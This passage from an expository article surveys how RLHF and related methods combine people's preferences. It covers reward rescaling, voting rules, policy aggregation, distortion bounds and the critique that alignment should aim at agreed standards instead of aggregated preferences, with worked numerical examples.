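The division makes more sense because Whitfill and Slocum say they are estimating the preferences of the model's developer, so they don't have to combine the interests of many people. The five annotators are then all estimating the same quantity, and dividing by the standard deviation corrects for differences in how they use the scale. This works only if the annotators saw comparable pairs, and in the training data each pair went to only one of them. On a small shared set, they agreed about 67 percent of the time. It is also unclear why the amount an annotator would pay for an improvement for herself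 should measure how much a developer values it.

For some of the data, annotators gave one reference improvement the value 1 and valued the others relative to it, rather than in money. This fixes the unit with a pair of outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order. It removes the effect of wealth, but it treats the reference improvement as equally important to everyone.

### Combining separate rewards

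Developers can also learn a separate reward for each person or group and combine the rewards openly. Conitzer and colleagues propose to do this in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict how a person with certain characteristics would rate an answer.
2. Draw a sample of characteristics that represents everyone the system will affect, and predict a rating for each simulated person.
3. Combine the ratings with an explicit rule, such as the sum or the lowest rating, and use the result as the reward in training.

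The proposal doesn't specify the rule for combining ratings or how to give them a common offset and unit. If the ratings come from comparisons, the offset for each prompt is arbitrary and the unit depends on how consistently each group chose, so developers have to set both before the combined ratings are meaningful.

Suppose two groups of equal size have rewards for four answers to a prompt. The first group's rewards are 4 for P, 2.4 for Q, 1 for a reference answer and 0 for the worst answer. The second group's are 6, 7, 6.5 and 5. The table compares P and Q on three scales:

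| Scale | First group: P and Q | Second group: P and Q | Higher sum | Higher lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 4 and 2.4 | 6 and 7 | P, 10 to 9.4 | P, 4 to 2.4 |
| Reference answer at 0 | 3 and 1.4 | −0.5 and 0.5 | P, 2.5 to 1.9 | Q, 0.5 to −0.5 |
| Each group's worst at 0 and best at 1 | 1 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 1 | Q, 1.6 to 1.5 | Q, 0.6 to 0.5 |

A reference answer fixes only the offset, so it can't change which answer has the higher sum, but it can change which answer's lowest score is higher. That also depends on which reference is chosen. If the reference were worth 3 to the first group and 5.5 to the second, P's lowest score would be higher, at 0.5 compared with −0.6 for the other answer.

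Fixing each group's range also fixes the unit, as in relative utilitarianism, and here it changes which answer has the highest sum. The result then depends on which answers developers include. Leaving the rewards as learned also means choosing a unit. If the second group had been more careful and its reward gaps had doubled, Q would lead by 2 points in that group. P leads by 1.6 in the first group, so Q would have the higher sum.

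Conitzer and colleagues also describe a version that needs no unit, in which several people rank the same answers and a voting rule combines their rankings before the reward model learns from them. But the result can also depend on which voting rule is used. In the paper's example with 23 voters and three candidates, the Borda count elects C, instant runoff elects A, and a method called ranked pairs elects B.

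Another option is to keep the ratings and take their median, which reduces the incentive to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to her own view, but the median stays at 6. However, the median requires ratings whose levels are comparable between people. Rewards learned from comparisons don't meet this requirement until someone sets their offsets.

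### Ranking whole policies

In machine learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, so a language model is a policy for choosing what to write. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) want to choose a policy for a group without comparing the sizes of people's rewards, because doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total reward.

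A policy can be described by how often it leads to each action in each situation. The set of all possible policies then forms a geometric shape, and the share of policies in any part of the shape is that part's share of the total volume. A person's score for a policy is the share of all policies that she likes no better than that one. Multiplying her rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score.

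Several rules can pick a policy from these scores. A version of the Borda count picks the policy with the highest total score, while max-quantile fairness picks the one whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three people score policy X at 80, 70 and 30 percent and policy Y at 50, 50 and 60 percent. The Borda count picks X because its total is 180, compared with 160 for Y. Max-quantile fairness picks Y because its lowest score is 50, compared with 30 for X. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gets a score of at least about 37 percent from every person, however many people there are and however much they disagree.

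The researchers tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses, where an inspector can visit only one at a time. Each of five simulated people cared about one warehouse, and they randomly varied the size of each person's losses. Maximising the sum of rewards left one of the five almost ignored. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, the sum scored 0.44, while the Borda count and max-quantile fairness each scored about 0.02.

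This comparison favours rules that ignore the size of rewards, because the researchers rescaled each person's results to run from 0 to 1 before measuring equality. If the large losses were real, giving priority to the people who bore them may have been right.

The method still relies on some comparisons between people. Adding the scores assumes that moving up past 10 percent of all policies is worth the same to everyone, and comparing the lowest scores assumes that a score of 50 percent means the same to everyone. The scores also depend on which policies are in the set. Almost every possible policy for a language model produces gibberish, so any fluent model would score close to 100 percent with everybody. Developers would first have to choose a narrower set of policies to compare.

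### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly a method that uses only comparisons can do. They define the method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method selects. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

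Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. People choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with each gap in utility multiplied by β, which measures how closely choices follow utilities. If someone values X at 1 and Y at 0, she picks X 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 99.3 percent of the time when β is 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

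(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many answers to choose from. This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. More data from other people doesn't help.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Take β = 5, and suppose 11.2 percent of people value a special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 88.8 percent value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. The minority picks the special answer 99.3 percent of the time and the majority picks it 43.8 percent of the time, so the special answer wins half of its comparisons overall. The other answers also tie with one another. The comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the special answer from the others, even though its average utility is 0.112, about two and a half times their average of 0.044.

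The minority's preference is 20 times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only about eight times as far from 50 percent. Because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, choice probabilities understate the strongest preferences the most. The guarantee also gets worse as people choose more consistently, because less randomness in their choices reveals less about how much they care.

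RLHF has a worse guarantee than this minimum. When nothing limits how far training can change the model, RLHF's distortion can reach about β or more for large β, but never exceeds the square of the formula above, which is about 6.4 when β is 5. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the starting model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

For example, suppose almost every comparison involves answer c, but the model has to stay so close to its starting point that it can hardly ever write c, so it has to choose between a and b. With β = 5, let 97 percent of people value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, and let the other 3 percent value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Answer a beats c in about 3.2 percent of comparisons and b beats c in about 3.6 percent, so b gets the higher reward. But a's average utility is 0.194 and b's is 0.03. People would also pick a over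 b about 71 percent of the time, but the data contain too few direct comparisons of a and b to reverse that ranking.

Nash learning from human feedback selects a model that is expected to win at least half of its comparisons against any other model the developer could choose. Gölz and colleagues prove that, whatever pairs the annotators see, its distortion never exceeds the lowest level any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison. The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to users' choices. The site's top model could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it, especially because the site compares new and highly ranked models more often.

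These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't estimate how often such cases occur. It also leaves open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared answers are sampled from the starting model, which is a more natural setup than the example with c.

Distortion also assumes that everybody's utilities are measured in the same units. Utilities run from 0 to 1 and β is the same for everybody, so the model treats a person who chooses more consistently between two answers as caring more about the difference. Without that assumption, the minority that seems to care 20 times as much might only be reading more carefully, and the average utility that the method fails to maximise would have no definite value.

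### Should training aim at combined preferences?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. RLHF already combines people's preferences, but the method is hard to see and nobody chose it on its merits. An explicit rule would let people examine and challenge the decision. Conitzer and colleagues also expect broader input to make systems fairer, catch more factual mistakes and increase public acceptance.

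Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether all annotators should count equally or more experienced ones should count for more. They also suggest that groups who disagree strongly could have separate AI systems instead of one based on a single average, much as a group of friends may split up and go to different restaurants. Separate systems would spare each group a compromise, but they aren't possible when a government needs one system for everyone.

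Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject combined preferences as the goal of alignment. In their view, an annotator who picks the more harmless answer is judging which answer better meets a standard, not reporting what she would like to read. Her choice is evidence about the standard, and adding up such choices doesn't measure how well off anyone is.

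Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a model that can write stories copied from copyrighted work. Most users might say they would enjoy such a model, but the same people might object once they consider the law and the interests of writers. A majority can also judge harm poorly, for instance if most annotators don't notice a slur against a group they don't belong to. The researchers suggest that copyright holders could have a veto in the first case, and that the people most affected by a harm could have more say about it.

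Some arguments for combining preferences start from Harsanyi's theorem, which depends on the axioms of expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rational agents have to satisfy those axioms. They want the people affected by an AI system to agree on standards for its role. An assistant's standards might include respecting its user's values, leaving hard personal choices to the user, and refusing to harm others. The assistant would still learn each user's preferences, but the standards would determine how it acts on them.

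On this view, annotators are making judgements, so averaging can reduce their errors. But they may disagree about what the standard requires, and a system with several standards has to trade one off against another. In the comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, even if everyone agreed about which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful, someone would still have to decide how much help is worth a given risk of harm.

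Negotiation can settle that without a common unit of utility, because each party only has to compare the proposed standard with what it would get otherwise. The outcome then depends on who takes part, because people left out have no influence, and on what happens if the parties fail to agree, because one that can live comfortably without an agreement can hold out for better terms. Conitzer and colleagues consider a different use of principles, treating each one as a voter that rates the answers. Combining those ratings again requires deciding how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth.
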